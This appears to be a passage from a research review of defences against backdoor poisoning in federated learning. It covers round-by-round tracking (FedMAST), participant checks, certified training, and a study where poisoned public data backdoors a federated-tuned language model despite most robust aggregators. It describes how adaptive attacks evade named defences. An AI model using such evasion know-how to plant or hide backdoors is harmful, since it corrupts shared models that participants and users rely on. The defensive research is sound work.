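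In tests on six datasets and nine attacks, the defence reduced the average attack success rate to about 1.67% when participants' data differed, and clean accuracy stayed within 1.5 points of the accuracy of a model trained without an attack. It reduces the influence of suspicious updates instead of rejecting them, so an honest participant that it flags by mistake still contributes something.

Dao and colleagues criticise defences that require clean data on the server, because federated learning is meant to keep data private. This objection is weaker here because Obioma and colleagues found that the 64 examples need not resemble the participants' data. Secure aggregation is a bigger problem, because the server must run each submitted model separately.

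### Following participants over many rounds

A participant whose updates are only slightly unusual may stand out over time. Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026), in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, combine checks within each round with records of earlier ones. One of their measures is a running average of a score s that reflects how an update's changes are distributed within the network's layers:

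D_new = α·D_old + (1 − α)·s

Suppose α is 0.9 and honest scores vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The running average for an honest participant then has a standard deviation of about 0.23, because high and low scores cancel out. A participant who always scores 1 would eventually have a running average near 1, more than four standard deviations from zero, even though no single score would stand out. When FedMAST flags a round as suspicious, it excludes that round's updates from its records so that poisoned updates do not gradually shift its baseline for normal behaviour.

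Over 200 rounds, FedMAST held six attacks to an average success rate of 1.51%, with a clean accuracy of 94.84%. Its designers then built an attack that took account of FedMAST. This attack succeeded 1.53% of the time against FedMAST, 32.84% against FLAME and 99.53% against AlignIns. AlignIns's earlier results therefore don't hold for every attacker, and FedMAST needs the same kind of test by a group that did not design it.

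Tracking participants across rounds works best in small federations. With 34,000 participants and 50 chosen per round, each participant takes part about once every 680 rounds, so five appearances would take about 3,400 rounds. FedMAST also needs visible updates and a stable identifier for each participant, which an anonymous system would not provide. Updates from a hospital with unusual patients will deviate in the same direction every time, so a long record could make the hospital look more suspicious.

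### Checks by participants and certified training

Participants can test the joint model on their own data and report problems. This works under secure aggregation because nobody needs to see an individual update. *Your Neighbors Know* (2026) applies a related idea to decentralised learning, using participants' local neighbourhoods to detect backdoors. But ordinary data rarely contain the trigger. If it appears in one in a million inputs, 100 participants testing 500 inputs each would have only about a 5% chance of encountering it. Participants are more likely to detect a backdoor that affects a rare but natural kind of input, because some of them may have examples of it, though robust aggregation tends to exclude those participants. Malicious participants can also file false reports.

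Certified training offers a guarantee instead of trying to detect poisoned updates. The guarantee is similar to that of voting among models, but covers a number of compromised participants rather than poisoned examples. In the comparison by Shejwalkar and colleagues, two certified methods reached 74.2% and 64.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 86.6% for plain averaging. The second method limits the size of the joint model's weights and adds noise to them, which a server can do without seeing individual updates. According to *TrojanDam* (2025), researchers generally believe that limiting updates and adding noise without a guarantee only slow a backdoor down. Noise can also reduce accuracy on minority data. When Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues increased it, accuracy fell further on the rare airline photographs than on ordinary images.

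### When honest participants carry the poison

All the filters above treat the majority as normal. In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) consider a case where that assumption can fail. Ten honest participants jointly fine-tune a language model by training adapters, but some have collected poisoned examples from public sources. The attacker does not need to compromise any device, so arguments about the cost of taking over phones do not apply.

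The researchers tested two models with 7 billion weights on two question-answering datasets. With 10% of all training examples poisoned, the backdoors succeeded between 92.79% and 99.51% of the time. With 2% poisoned, they still succeeded more than 70% of the time.

Krum and a method that analyses the frequency patterns of updates kept the attack's success rate near zero while fewer than half of the participants had poisoned data. Once most participants had poisoned data, every defence tested became much less effective. The median has the same weakness. If three poisoned updates have a value of 1.4 and two clean updates have a value of 1.0, the median is 1.4 and the clean updates are the outliers.

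To follow the backdoor through training, Zhao and colleagues measured how much of the joint update u pointed in the backdoor's direction v, a list of numbers with length 1:

signal-to-noise ratio = (u · v)² / ‖u − (u · v)v‖²

For u = (1, 2) and v = (1, 0), the ratio is 1/4. During training, the ratio rose quickly at first, peaked and then declined. Once the model has learned the backdoor, poisoned examples change it little, and affected participants' updates look much like clean ones. A server that starts checking late may therefore miss the period when the signal is strongest. The researchers estimated v by comparing affected participants with clean ones, which a real server could not do. They suggest more research on having participants screen their own data, since they can read their own examples.

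### Tests that would settle more

Most of the successful detectors need individual updates, so the most useful advance would be detection under secure aggregation. One compromise would be to give the server the totals of small groups. If honest updates have a standard deviation of σ and a poisoned one is 6σ from the average, it stands out when examined alone. In a group of g participants, random variation in the total grows by a factor of √g, so the poisoned update shifts the total by only 6/√g standard deviations, or 1.9 for a group of ten and 0.6 for a group of 100. Smaller groups reveal more about each participant, and rejecting a group of ten because of one attacker also excludes nine honest participants. Researchers should report all of these drawbacks together.

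Participants might instead prove cryptographically that their hidden updates obey a size limit, but the likely obstacle is computation. In *Repurposing Backdoors for Good*, Qin, Yang and Tang (2026) note that existing cryptographic checks on a server's total scale poorly with model size. Their alternative was over 1,000 times faster on one image network, but it detects dishonest servers rather than dishonest participants. It also has participants plant temporary, harmless signals in the model, which a backdoor detector might flag as an attack.

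Tests should include realistic numbers of attackers, and many rounds with none. A benchmark with 10% attackers understates how much false alarms can outnumber real detections. If only 0.01% of clients are attackers, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of honest updates raises about 500 false alarms for every malicious update it could catch. Running targeted attacks with 0.01% and 0.1% attackers against plain averaging and norm-bounding would directly test Shejwalkar and colleagues' argument.

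Average accuracy does not show which participants those false alarms harm. If a model is 90% accurate for 99 participants and 30% accurate for one, the average is still 89.4%. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues divide the lowest accuracy for any participant by the highest, which gives 0.33 here. Researchers could report this ratio and how often the server accepts each honest participant's updates. They could also include honest participants with rare data in every test.

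The language-model experiments by Zhao and colleagues are only a start, since they used ten participants, similar data and short answers. Larger tests should vary the participants' languages and tasks, spread the poison through shared public datasets, and track the updates from the first round. They could also try the weight checks developed for downloaded adapters. A server that can see individual submissions could run those checks on every adapter before merging it.
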